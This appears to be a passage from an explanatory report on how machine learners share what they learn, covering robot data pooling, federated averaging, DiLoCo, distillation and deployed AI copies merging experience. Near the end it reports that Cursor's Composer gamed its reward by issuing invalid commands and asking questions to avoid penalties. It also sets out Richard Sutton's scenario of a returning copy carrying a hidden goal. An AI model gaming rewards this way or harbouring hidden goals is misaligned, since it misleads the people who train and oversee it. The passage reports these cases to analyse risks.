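A separate experiment with the kitchen robot provides a fairer comparison, using the 55-billion-parameter network trained with and without other robots' data. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, the robot succeeded 61 per cent of the time with the extra data and 62 per cent without it. On skills that appeared in the WidowX recordings but not in the kitchen robot's own, the extra data raised success from 27 to 76 per cent. When O'Neill and colleagues removed the WidowX recordings from the pool, the rate fell to 43 per cent, which eliminated about two-thirds of the gain.

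So pooling gave this robot new skills without making it noticeably better at handling unfamiliar surroundings. Another laboratory had already done the practice for those skills, so the kitchen robot needed none of its own. That could save far more time than adding another identical robot to a fleet. Yet O'Neill and colleagues didn't test the model on types of robot missing from the training data, or on robots with very different sensors. They also have no rule for predicting when transfer will help.

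### Why averaging two networks usually fails

Laboratories could avoid sending recordings if they could average their finished networks, but the average of two good solutions can be a bad one, as it was for the tossing machines with different launch angles. Averaging two neural networks can fail even when both have learned exactly the same thing.

Take a tiny network with two internal units:

output = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x)

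In the first network, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is −1. An input of 3 gives 3 + 0 = 3, and an input of −3 gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the network calculates how far x is from zero. The second network has the two weights swapped, so w₁ is −1 and w₂ is 1, but it gives the same output as the first for every input. Averaging the two networks' weights makes both weights 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

The random values a network starts from largely determine what each unit learns to do. The units in a layer of 200 can be arranged in 200! equivalent orders, a number with 375 digits, so two networks with different starting values will almost never have their units in the same order.

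McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, averaged the weights of two networks that read handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. On the full set of training examples, the averaged network did much worse than either original when the two had started from different random values, but much better than either when they had started from the same values. With a common start, each unit probably keeps roughly the same role in both networks, so averaging can combine what the two have learned.

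### Federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues used this finding to train one model on data held on many phones. People's photos and messages are private, and phones often have slow connections. In *federated averaging*, the data stay on the phone:

1. A server picks a random group of phones and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own data, usually for many updates.
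3. The phones send back their new parameters.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to phones with more data, and starts the next round from the result.

If a phone with 300 examples returns 0.2 for some parameter and one with 100 examples returns 0.6, the weighted average is (300 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.3. If each phone makes only one update per round, using all its data, federated averaging is the same as averaging gradients.

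In the main digit experiment, 10 of 100 simulated phones took part in each round. The table shows how many rounds they needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy. In one version, each phone had a random sample of digits, and in the other, most had only two of the ten digits.

| Updates per phone per round | Rounds, random samples | Rounds, mostly two digits each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 626 | 483 |
| 5 | 179 | 1,000 |
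| 60 (batches of 10) | 34 | 350 |
| 300 | 20 | 229 |
| 1,200 | 18 | 173 |

Training longer between exchanges cut the number of rounds by a factor of up to 35 when the phones had similar data. When the phones had different digits, the largest reduction was a factor of 2.8, and some settings were slower than averaging gradients. Even with similar data, raising the number of local updates from 300 to 1,200 saved only two rounds.

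Adding phones showed the opposite pattern, helping more when their data differed. With random samples and 300 updates per round, training took 50 rounds with one phone per round, 18 with ten and 16 with all 100. When most phones had examples of only two digits, it took 956, 206 and 97 rounds. Going from ten phones to 100 therefore saved almost nothing with similar data but more than halved the number of rounds with different data. When each phone has data the others lack, more of them have to take part in each round.

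Differences between phones don't always slow learning. In another test, each simulated phone held the lines of one Shakespeare character, and the model learned to predict the next letter. Federated averaging cut the number of rounds 95-fold, from 3,906 to 41. When McMahan and colleagues divided the lines evenly and at random, the reduction was only 13-fold. They think characters with long parts made local training especially useful. However, too many passes through the local data could make training stall or fail.

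These reductions are in rounds of communication, the measure that matters for phones that connect to the server only a few times a day. The same method would save much less time in a data centre with fast connections.

### Language models trained in several data centres

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) adapted federated averaging to language models in *DiLoCo*. Normally, the thousands of chips training a model must be in one place because they exchange gradients at every update. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) lets several groups of chips work far apart.

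All the workers start from the same parameters, and each makes 500 updates on its own part of the training text. For each parameter, the program then averages the workers' changes. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and three workers end at 0.90, 0.94 and 0.86. The average change is −0.10, so plain averaging would give 0.90. DiLoCo treats this average as a gradient and adds *momentum*, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. A parameter that the workers lower round after round falls faster than it would by plain averaging. Every worker then starts the next 500 updates from the new values.

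Douillard and colleagues tested this on a 150-million-parameter model already trained for 24,000 updates in the ordinary way. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Relative time | Relative computing | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One worker | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
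| Eight workers, averaging every gradient | 1 | 8 | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 1 | 8 | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many updates | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

The times exclude communication, where DiLoCo has its main advantage. Averaging every gradient takes 64,000 exchanges, whereas DiLoCo takes 128. At four bytes per parameter, each worker sends about 77 gigabytes with DiLoCo instead of 38 terabytes. DiLoCo also had slightly lower perplexity than ordinary gradient averaging. However, Douillard and colleagues tuned the settings of DiLoCo's averaging step and left the ordinary training settings unchanged, so a better-tuned baseline might have closed the gap.

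The last row shows that successive updates still improve a model more than parallel ones. One worker doing eight times the computing in sequence produced the best model, but took eight times as long.

Exchanging every 1,000 updates instead of every 50 cut communication by a factor of 20 and raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. With eight workers, perplexity was also nearly the same whether they had random samples of text (15.08) or text on different subjects (15.02). For language models, then, a common starting point and regular averaging seem to make up for quite large differences in data.

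When the workers trained on text about different subjects, perplexity was 15.18 with four workers, 15.02 with eight, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64. Going from eight workers to 64 took eight times the computing and barely changed perplexity.

Google DeepMind has since removed most of the waiting. Its Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times, while training continues. All the workers still have to keep pace with one another, so one broken chip can stop them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which a central program combines fragments from whichever workers are ready, provided there are enough of them. It gives more weight to workers that have processed more text. When a worker recovers from a breakdown, it loads the current parameters and resumes training.

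Splitting chips into separate groups matters most when there are very large numbers of them. If each chip fails once a year, a group of 2.4 million has a failure about every 13 seconds. In simulations, sixteen separate groups did useful work 86 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for one tightly connected group, even though that group could continue without the failed chips. These chip numbers are hypothetical, and the real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that the models trained in those experiments performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

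According to ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] 구글, 학습·추론 모두 효율로 승부…AI 인프라 판 흔든다* (roughly, "Google competes on efficiency in both training and inference"), Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, connected by links carrying 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with earlier synchronised methods. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients would take between 38 and 96 seconds to send, so waiting for that transfer at every update would leave the chips idle most of the time. The 20-fold figure therefore reflects how poorly ordinary training suits slow links, and doesn't mean that four regions learn 20 times as fast as one.

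### 102 agents with one task each

Averaging requires the learners to share one set of parameters. Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*, avoided this by giving each task its own small module. In their experiment, called SKILL, agents learned 102 image classification tasks, such as distinguishing flower species or car models. Together the tasks had 5,033 categories and about two million training images.

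Every agent has the same ready-made backbone, a network of 22.9 million parameters that turns an image into 2,048 numbers. Its weights never change. To learn a task, an agent trains only a final layer that turns those numbers into a choice of category and, optionally, small adjustments to the backbone's output at each unit. It then sends the layer and any adjustments to all the other agents, which add them to their collections.

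An agent also needs a way to choose the right module for a new picture. Each module comes with either a summary of the features the backbone extracts from its training images or five sample images per category. The agent compares the picture with every summary it has, picks the closest task and loads that module. In total, an agent sends between 0.8 and 1.8 megabytes per task, compared with about 92 megabytes for the whole network.

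Training a single network on cars can spoil what it has learned about flowers. In SKILL, adding a car module leaves the flower module unchanged. After all 102 tasks, SKILL's agents classified 67 to 72 per cent of test images correctly, depending on the version. The best of the eight existing methods that Ge and colleagues tested classified 56 per cent correctly, even though it was told which task each image belonged to. As tasks accumulated, SKILL got worse only at choosing the right module, which it did every time with one task and 85 to 87 per cent of the time with 102.

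USC Viterbi, the engineering school where the researchers worked, reports that 102 agents with one task each cut the learning time by a factor of 101.5. That is a parallel efficiency of 0.995, higher than any of the robot fleets achieved. Efficiency was this high because the tasks were independent, so no agent had to wait for another's results and there was no series of rounds to set a minimum time.

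The real saving could be much smaller. Ge and colleagues counted calculations instead of measuring time, and divided the total work equally among the agents. But the tasks have different numbers of images, and the group finishes only when its slowest agent does. If the largest task took five times as long as the average one, 102 agents would be only about 20 times faster than one.

Collecting modules also doesn't make an agent better at a task it already knows. Ge and colleagues did get some benefit of that kind by starting the training for a new category from the weights of a similar old one. This raised accuracy on a set of indoor scenes from 52 to 71 per cent with three training images per category, but only from 86 to 89 per cent with all the training images. As with the robots, learning from others' tasks was most useful when an agent had few examples of its own.

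Laurent Itti, who led the work, told USC Viterbi that the approach could grow to thousands or millions of tasks. His group's results give reason to doubt this. They fitted a straight line to the accuracy of one of their two methods for choosing a module, and the line falls to 35 per cent at 500 tasks, a number they consider realistic, and to zero at about 800. The decline may well level off, and better summaries would help. Even so, sending every module to every agent becomes impractical at a million tasks, because each agent would have to store at least 800 gigabytes of modules and compare each picture with a million summaries.

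### A society of separate learners

Itti and Ge also co-wrote a broader proposal, *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024). It describes many separate AI units that would keep learning throughout their working lives and share what they learn. They would run at "the edge", meaning on devices such as phones, robots and sensors rather than in data centres. In ordinary federated learning, many devices improve one central model for one task. Here, each unit would have its own model, learn different tasks one after another, and request knowledge from other units when needed.

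A unit would have to add outside knowledge to its own without forgetting, use that knowledge to learn new tasks faster, request or send particular pieces of it, and organise all this without a central authority. Soltoggio and colleagues expect such a group to be more robust than a single model. The group would lose little knowledge if a few units failed, and a mistake by one would do less damage. Only one unit would need to have a dangerous experience, such as a fall, for the others to learn from it.

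They suggest measuring both the speed-up and how much more n units achieve than one in a given time. However, their graphs show desired results for fictional agents, and they list the central problems as unsolved, including what to share, when to share it, and how one unit among millions would find the knowledge relevant to it. SKILL handled the last problem by sending everything to every agent. That works for 102 tasks, but a system with millions of units needs a more selective method.

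### Training specialists and combining them

Developers of language models already use a more centralised version of this idea. They train several specialist models, for example in mathematics, coding and tool use, and then distil them into one. Training the specialists separately lets developers use rewards suited to each field and avoids negative transfer between fields during that stage.

Training specialists in parallel may also save time. One training run can use only so many copies before it reaches its critical batch size, but four separate runs can use four times as many. Suppose each of four fields needs 1,000 successive updates and practice in one doesn't help with the others. A single model learning them in turn would need 4,000 updates, whereas four specialists could each do their 1,000 at the same time, leaving only the distillation. If the fields have a lot in common, one model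 trained on a mixture of them could need far fewer than 4,000, and the advantage would shrink.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes an earlier model in the same family as MiMo-V2.6, calls its method *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. It rejects the simpler options of merging the specialists' parameters and training the student to copy a fixed set of examples the specialists wrote. *ME-VLM* (2026) combines a specialist in physical environments with one in planning and using tools. It explains that fixed examples don't directly correct the student's own mistakes, a weakness they share with demonstrations for robots.

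In on-policy distillation, the student therefore makes the attempt itself, and a teacher scores every token. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) gives the score as

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student wrote a token that it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives that token 0.8, the score is log 1.6, or about 0.47, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is about −1.61. Unlike in GRPO, each token gets its own score, so the student gets much more information per attempt.

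When the student's probabilities match the teacher's, the score is zero and learning stops. A student that learns from nothing else is therefore limited by its teacher. MiMo-V2.5, another model from the series, adds a reward for the outcome of the whole attempt, so the student can still improve when it finds a better method than its teacher's. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* also reports that one of the model's teachers can be a frozen copy of the student from before distillation. This keeps the student from drifting on tasks where the other teachers would push it into unfamiliar behaviour.

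Developers differ in how much of each teacher's opinion they use. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers and compared the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Micius-Flash* (2026), on a model for engineering tasks, uses four teachers and only the 32 tokens that the teacher considers most likely, with all the others lumped together. Writing p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the student's error on each token is the sum of p × log(p/q) over these 33 categories. For a shortened example with only two tokens and a remainder, suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The error is

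0.7 × log 1.4 + 0.2 × log 0.67 + 0.1 × log 0.5 ≈ 0.085

and it would be zero if the two sets of probabilities matched.

The teachers' outputs can also conflict. A mathematics specialist may work through every step where a specialist in following instructions would answer in one line. *Micius-Flash* prevents direct conflict by sending each attempt only to the teacher for that type of task. But the student still has one set of parameters, so what it learns from one teacher can interfere with what it learned from another, as one robot's data interfered with another's in the small RT-1-X network. The fair test is to compare the finished student with each specialist in that specialist's field, because an average over all fields could hide a loss in one.

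*ME-VLM* cites research showing that distillation also requires the student and teacher to behave in compatible ways and the teacher to have abilities the student lacks. If the student's attempts are very different from what the teacher would produce, the teacher's scores may be a poor guide to what the student should do next.

### How alike the learners need to be

The less the learners have in common, the further they have to move from sharing parameters directly:

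| What the learners have in common | What they can share | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same current parameters | Gradients | An exchange at every update |
| The same starting parameters | Averaged parameters | Drifting apart between exchanges |
| The same unchanging backbone | Add-on modules | Choosing the right module |
| The same tokens, or outputs that a program can translate | Token probabilities, by distillation | Conflicting teachers |
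| Only a common format for recordings | Experience | Negative transfer |

Networks that began as copies of the same model can be averaged, but the result may not work well. Long training on different tasks can move their weights far apart, so developers may prefer to combine them by distillation. Distillation takes more computing than averaging because the student has to make new attempts and the teachers have to score them.

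Robots with different bodies usually have to share experience, and the format of their records determines how much they can learn from each other. Suppose one tossing machine has a stronger motor than another. If their records give the voltage sent to the motor, the same voltage produces a different throw on each machine, and pooling the records could make both worse. If the records give the ball's launch speed instead, each machine can use the other's throws and only has to learn for itself which voltage produces which speed.

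## Deployed AI copies that would learn on the job and merge what they learn

In all the cases so far, a developer chose what the agents practised. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects future AI systems to do much of their learning after release, in real jobs. If thousands of copies each learned a different job and a developer could combine what they learned, one model would have more working experience than any person could gain in a lifetime.

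### The argument and its premises

Sutskever described the idea in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that even people aren't general intelligences in the sense AI companies have in mind, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. A superintelligence might likewise start out like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and is eager to learn. Its developer would deploy it as a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn by trial and error.

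Patel took this further. Such a learner might become better than people at AI research and improve itself, but he argued that it wouldn't have to. His argument has five premises, and he leaves the last two unstated:

1. A developer can build a model that learns a job by doing it, about as well as a person does, and remembers what it learned.
2. Companies put copies of the model to work in every kind of job.
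3. The developer can combine what the copies learn in one model without losing much of it.
4. What a copy learns in one workplace helps in others, or at least does no harm there.
5. Employers and the law allow the developer to pool it.

He concludes that this one model could do every job in the economy and would be functionally superintelligent "even without any sort of recursive self-improvement in software", that is, without having to redesign its own program.

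Patel asked Sutskever whether he therefore expected an intelligence explosion, and Sutskever answered by talking about economic growth. He thinks very rapid growth is possible, because companies would have strong reasons to use many fast learners. But regulation could hold them back, and the world is big and parts of it move slowly. He neither accepted nor rejected, in that answer, Patel's suggestion that merging would lead to superintelligence.

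Later in the interview, Patel suggested that one company could have a copy learn each job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a "strong intuition" that things would go differently. He expects companies to specialise, because a company that has used a great deal of computing and experience to become excellent at litigation, for example, would be expensive to catch up with. This is a prediction about markets and doesn't show that merging would fail.

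The argument is strongest for increasing the number of jobs a model can learn. Patel guesses that new employees at Sutskever's company become productive after about six months. If a model needed six months for each of 1,000 jobs, one copy would take 500 years to learn them in turn, while 1,000 copies working in parallel would take six months. The speedup would equal the number of copies, as it nearly did for the 102 image classifiers with one task each. But each job would still take six months to learn unless experience from the other jobs helped.

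The deployment premise is also easier to believe for office work than for physical work. Copies would need robot bodies to learn plumbing or nursing, and the largest robot fleet described earlier had only 96 robots and needed people to reset the scene after each attempt.

### How Patel's view developed

Patel had imagined a company made up of merging copies in a January 2025 essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast site, *What fully automated firms will look like*. Its central model, which he calls "mega-Sundar" after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, keeps making specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learn, so it has information from every customer conversation and engineering decision. Patel expects it to merge this learning by better methods than averaging gradients. It might read the copies' summaries, exchange internal signals with them, or have specific insights written into its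 weights. He doesn't explain how the weight edits would work, and he is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms would operate.

Patel is more cautious about timing in his later essays. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he called continual learning a huge bottleneck. He had tried using language models for chores such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, but couldn't coach them to improve as he could a human assistant.

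In December 2025, he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He expects it to arrive in stages, with one laboratory making a start and others building on it, so he doesn't expect runaway gains for the first to achieve it. If he is right, deployment would speed up collective progress gradually, and no single model would suddenly be able to do every job.

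### A coding model that changes every five hours

A language model can learn a good deal from the text in a conversation, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to a form of amnesia. A lasting change to the model's parameters usually requires another training run. People in the industry disagree about how hard this is to fix. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sutskever agrees with Patel that it is a major obstacle, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said there is some evidence for a more hopeful view.

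Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already shortens the wait to a few hours. Cursor says its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains the model on which suggestions users accept and reject. Cursor reports that releasing a new version and gathering data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours, long enough for 25 to 33 million requests. A version trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the one before, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher. If programmers otherwise worked as before, they accepted almost the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want.

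In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a similar system at Cursor for training Composer, a model that carries out whole coding requests. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates all the weights and checks whether the new version has got worse before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so the training data comes from a recent version of the model.

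Cursor compared versions by giving them to different users and found small but useful gains. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles produced these gains, so Composer's speed of learning is unknown. Much of the improvement still seems to come from practice before release. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes that model's improvement to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods.

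Cursor's copies also don't learn separately. Every copy of a version has the same parameters, and one learner pools their experience, as in the robot fleets. The system is therefore good evidence that a deployed model can keep improving at a job it already does, but little evidence that a copy can learn a new one.

Cycle time would be a bigger obstacle in most jobs other than programming. Programmers usually react to an edit within an hour. At five hours per cycle, 1,000 successive improvements take about seven months. If an AI copy working as a doctor had to wait three months to learn whether each treatment worked, 1,000 cycles would take 250 years. A learner that needed only a few cycles, as people seem to, would avoid this problem, so Patel's argument depends heavily on its first premise. Sutskever says today's models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He has ideas about why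 but declined to discuss them, and he expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* defends the optimists by arguing that future systems wouldn't need millions of examples of every job. AI systems doing research inside a data centre would first invent a far more efficient learning method, and then a few months of ordinary, messy data could be enough. This may be right, but it relies on AI systems becoming superhuman at AI research, which Patel's argument was meant not to require.

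### Sharing notes instead of parameters

In most experiments where deployed agents learn from each other, the agents share written notes, and the model's parameters do not change. An agent writes a note about what worked and saves it in a shared store. Before a later task, a program searches the store and adds the most relevant notes to the model's input.

Suppose one of the tossing machines learns that a heavy ball needs an extra 0.2 metres per second. It could share this by changing a and b, but that would alter every throw, including throws with light balls. It could instead share the sentence "With the heavy ball, throw 0.2 metres per second faster." A machine with a different policy could use that sentence, provided it can read and can identify which ball it is holding.

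| | Notes | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use them | Any agent that can read them | Agents running the same model |
| When they take effect | When a search finds them | All the time |
| Cost of each use | Searching and extra reading | None |
| Removing one item | Delete the note | Difficult, and may require retraining |
| What gets lost | Anything the writer left out | Older skills that an update spoils |

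*Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues, 2026) argues for notes and other stored records because updating a large model's parameters after every experience would take too much time and computing. Knowledge in parameters can also be inflexible. A model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" may be unable to say who Aristotle's teacher was, though it could answer easily if the sentence were in its prompt. The researchers work for Kioxia, which makes memory chips and would benefit if AI systems stored more.

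Notes have their own weaknesses. A person can write down the right speed for a heavy ball but would struggle to describe how to balance a bicycle. Models may also give a note too much importance. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5 always mentioned a note about an apple, even where it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored the note. Patel sees a possible advantage in the limits of language, since putting something into words can force an agent to work out what it has learned.

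Yamanaka and colleagues tested sharing on general-knowledge questions. Ten agents answered 50 questions each and shared their successful attempts and the rules they drew from them. Their success rate reached 0.62, which a single agent needed 500 questions to reach. The design made this apparently perfect efficiency likely. The ten agents took turns within each round, and Yamanaka and colleagues plotted the last one, which could use everything the other nine had just stored. It therefore had almost the same memory as a single agent that had answered all the questions itself. The agents also seem to have received the same 50 questions in different orders, so the shared memory may often have contained an answer to the question an agent was working on.

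### A controlled test with 20 users

In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding experiment, comparing agents that could use only their own user's notes with otherwise matched agents that could also use other users' notes. Both kinds of agent received at most five notes per task, so the sharing agents didn't simply have more to read.

In the main test, agents for 20 simulated users carried out 252 tasks on recorded web pages. For each website, one user had the practice examples and a different user had the test tasks. An agent's own notes therefore covered other websites but never the one in the test. The table shows the percentage of steps in which the agent chose both the right item on the page and the right action:

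| Model | No notes | Own user's notes | Own and shared notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 36.9 | 43.1 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 36.8 | 44.2 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 32.2 | 40.7 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.1 | 45.3 | 47.6 |

Sharing helped all four models, by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. Hu and colleagues then redistributed the examples among users. When about half of the test tasks were on websites that the agent's own user had already practised on, the largest gain fell from 4.1 points to 1.3. When nearly all of the tasks were on such websites, that gain disappeared. Sharing helped because it gave agents experience they lacked.

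The notes in this test came from human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, the success rate fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 points without it. Subtracting these drops from the Qwen figures in the table leaves 41.3 per cent with sharing and 41.5 per cent without it, so sharing no longer gives an advantage. This is a serious problem for Patel's argument, because copies at work would mostly learn from their own attempts.

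Another of their tests is more encouraging. Agents for 56 users handled deliveries, shopping and travel, starting with no notes on how to do the tasks. They added notes only after completing a task successfully. Sharing these notes raised the average success rate by 1.3 to 2.5 points, depending on the model. So agents can learn from each other's work if there is a reliable way to tell successes from failures. The test software did this automatically, but in many jobs nobody can tell straight away whether the work was good.

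Pools of notes also need editing. On a set of coding tasks, one method merged similar notes and deleted poor ones, while another kept adding notes and removed only exact duplicates. In three trials, the edited pools ended up with 40, 17 and 1 notes, and the others with more than 460 each. The edited pools gave better results every time. Most of the agents' notes were evidently repetitive, and a million deployed copies would probably produce even more repetition.

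### How much one job teaches about another

In the delivery and travel test, letting an agent look up its own user's preferences raised the success rate by 12 to 20 points, while shared experience from other users added at most 2.5 points. Similarly, general skill helps a new employee, but much of the job is knowing what a particular boss and set of customers want. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel regards sharing knowledge across copies as a key advantage of future AI systems, but thinks people underrate how much depends on the particular company and context.

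*MemCo (2026)* likewise warns that the value of shared experience can depend on the environment and the decision. Some lessons from different workplaces conflict. If one office writes the day first in dates and another writes the month first, a model that averages the two habits will get some dates wrong in both. It has to learn where each rule applies as well as the rule itself.

Hu and colleagues also tried a version in which agents could see other users' preferences. They labelled each preference with its owner and told the agents not to treat other users' preferences as instructions. Some agents applied those preferences anyway, and the average success rate was lower for all four models than when each agent could see only its own user's preferences.

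There is some evidence that experience from one job helps in another when the tasks are similar, such as using the same website for different people. For jobs as different as litigation and nursing, this is still an assumption. Common skills such as planning and checking one's work might well carry over, as tool use did in DeepSeek's synthetic environments, but testing this would require comparing copies that learned alone with copies that pooled experience across many occupations.

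### Permission to pool

The most useful lessons from a workplace are often the ones its owner wants to keep private. A copy at a law firm might learn how the firm negotiates, which could help a copy at a rival firm. Patel writes in his essay on automated companies that once any company can copy skilled labour, its main protection against competitors will be its own knowledge and data. Employers may therefore resist letting the developer pool everything their copies learn, since they would lose that protection.

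Removing names and details from the notes protects privacy only partly. The system in *XferAgent (2026)* strips out anything specific to the task before sharing and leaves the original task with the agent that did it. *XferAgent* reports that agents still gained from one another's experience, but acknowledges that these measures don't formally guarantee privacy. A general-sounding note such as "Suppliers accept late payment if you mention the merger" can reveal a secret without naming anyone.

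Yamanaka and colleagues add that pooled experience may contain personal data covered by laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They note that most research on shared memory, including their own, leaves privacy and security to future work. Notes are again easier to handle than parameters, because a company that must remove someone's data can delete a note but can't easily find the corresponding change among a trillion weights.

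Cursor shows that a company can pool experience from many customers in at least one occupation, although Jackson and colleagues don't discuss consent or confidentiality. Pooling is easier within one organisation, the setting Hu and colleagues have in mind, where each employee has a separate agent. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. But a model that learns only from one employer's staff will learn only that employer's jobs. A single model that learns from every job would need permission from competing companies, and these experiments provide no evidence that they would give it.

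### When a copy brings back something harmful

The parameters of copies that spent months in different jobs might drift too far apart to average. A developer can instead train one model on all the copies' experience, as Cursor does. However, new training can damage old skills, and a model that learns thousands of jobs has many skills at risk. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers this forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so this is a prediction about their own project. In the meantime, developers can mix old examples into the new training, or leave the parameters fixed and record what the copies learn in notes.

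Sutton is more worried about what the copies might bring back. In an interview with Patel, he imagined an AI system that has gained extra computing power and could either think harder or send a copy of itself to learn something on the other side of the world and report back. The copy might have changed too much for the original to reabsorb it. Worse, its knowledge might contain the equivalent of a virus or a hidden goal, which could take over the original.

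This is an argument and not an experimental result, but Composer has already learned bad habits from its work without anyone attacking it. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Each new version goes to every user, so a habit like this spreads to all the copies at once.

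Jackson and colleagues reply that real users are harder to fool than a test. A cheating model annoys people, and each trick reveals a flaw in the reward that engineers can fix, as they did in both of these cases. This works for faults users notice, but a hidden goal of the kind Sutton describes might cause no complaints until it was too late.

When copies update shared parameters with an average gradient, one bad example among a million has little effect, but when they share notes, a single bad one can determine what an agent does whenever a search finds it. Suppose a million copies each submit one note a day, one note in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones. One harmful note would still get through every day. Yamanaka and colleagues suggest basing decisions on many experiences instead of one. In their small test with slot machines, an agent that used average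 results earned much more than one that stayed with a machine after a win and switched after a loss. Averages protect well against occasional mistakes but less well against an attacker who submits thousands of matching notes.

The obvious precaution is to treat whatever a copy brings back as untrusted. The developer keeps the original unchanged, tests the updated version separately, and returns to the old one if something goes wrong. Cursor's checks before each release are a simple form of this. People could help with the checking if there were little to read, but Cursor gathers several billion tokens in every five-hour cycle. One billion tokens is roughly 750 million words, which would take one person almost six years of nonstop reading. Software therefore has to do nearly all the checking, unless the company lets its model learn much more slowly.

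## Many AI researchers at work in parallel, and the pace of progress

If the copies learn to do AI research, their discoveries can improve the next model. Adding copies could then speed up collective progress, the yearly improvement of the best systems, as well as shorten a single training run. The size of the gain depends on how often the copies discover different things, which depends partly on who shares results with whom.

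### When sharing everything holds a group back

Suppose five tossing machines throw underarm and hit the bin 50 per cent of the time, while five others throw overarm and hit it 40 per cent of the time. With practice, underarm would reach 60 per cent and overarm 90. If every machine sees every result and copies the best method so far, the overarm machines switch to underarm, and none discovers that overarm is better with practice. If each machine sees only its neighbours' results, some may practise overarm long enough to overtake the rest.

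David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this problem in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). They had 100 simulated problem-solvers look for the best string of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depended on several of the others, so there were many mediocre strings that no single change could improve. In each round, a problem-solver copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better. Otherwise it tried changing one of its choices and kept the change if it helped.

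When everyone could see everyone else, the best early string reached the whole group in one round, and from then on they all improved the same string. When they stood in a line and saw only the people next to them, a good string could take 99 rounds to get from one end to the other, so the others kept improving different strings in the meantime. The fully connected group was ahead at first, but the group in a line found better solutions in the end.

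Those problem-solvers copied finished solutions, whereas most agents in the earlier cases shared experience or gradients. In *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022) tested whether the same thing happens when agents share experience. Their system, SAPIENS, has ten agents, each with its own neural network and store of experience. After an episode, an agent may copy a random sample of its records into its neighbours' stores. They compared several networks: one connecting every agent, a ring, a "small world" of mostly local links with a few long ones, and a changing network in which agents work in pairs and sometimes visit another pair.

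The agents played a game in which combining two elements can create a new one, which can then go into further combinations. There were three versions:

- On the *single path*, each new element leads to the next, and there is nothing to distract the agent.
- With *merging paths*, two paths each lead to a modest reward, but an agent that combines elements from both can reach a much larger one.
- With the *best of ten paths*, one path pays far more than the other nine.

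Full sharing did worst with merging paths. The table shows how often at least one agent in the group found the best solution:

| Arrangement | Success with merging paths |
| --- | --- |
| Pairs with visits | 65% |
| Small world | 30% |
| Ring | 20% |
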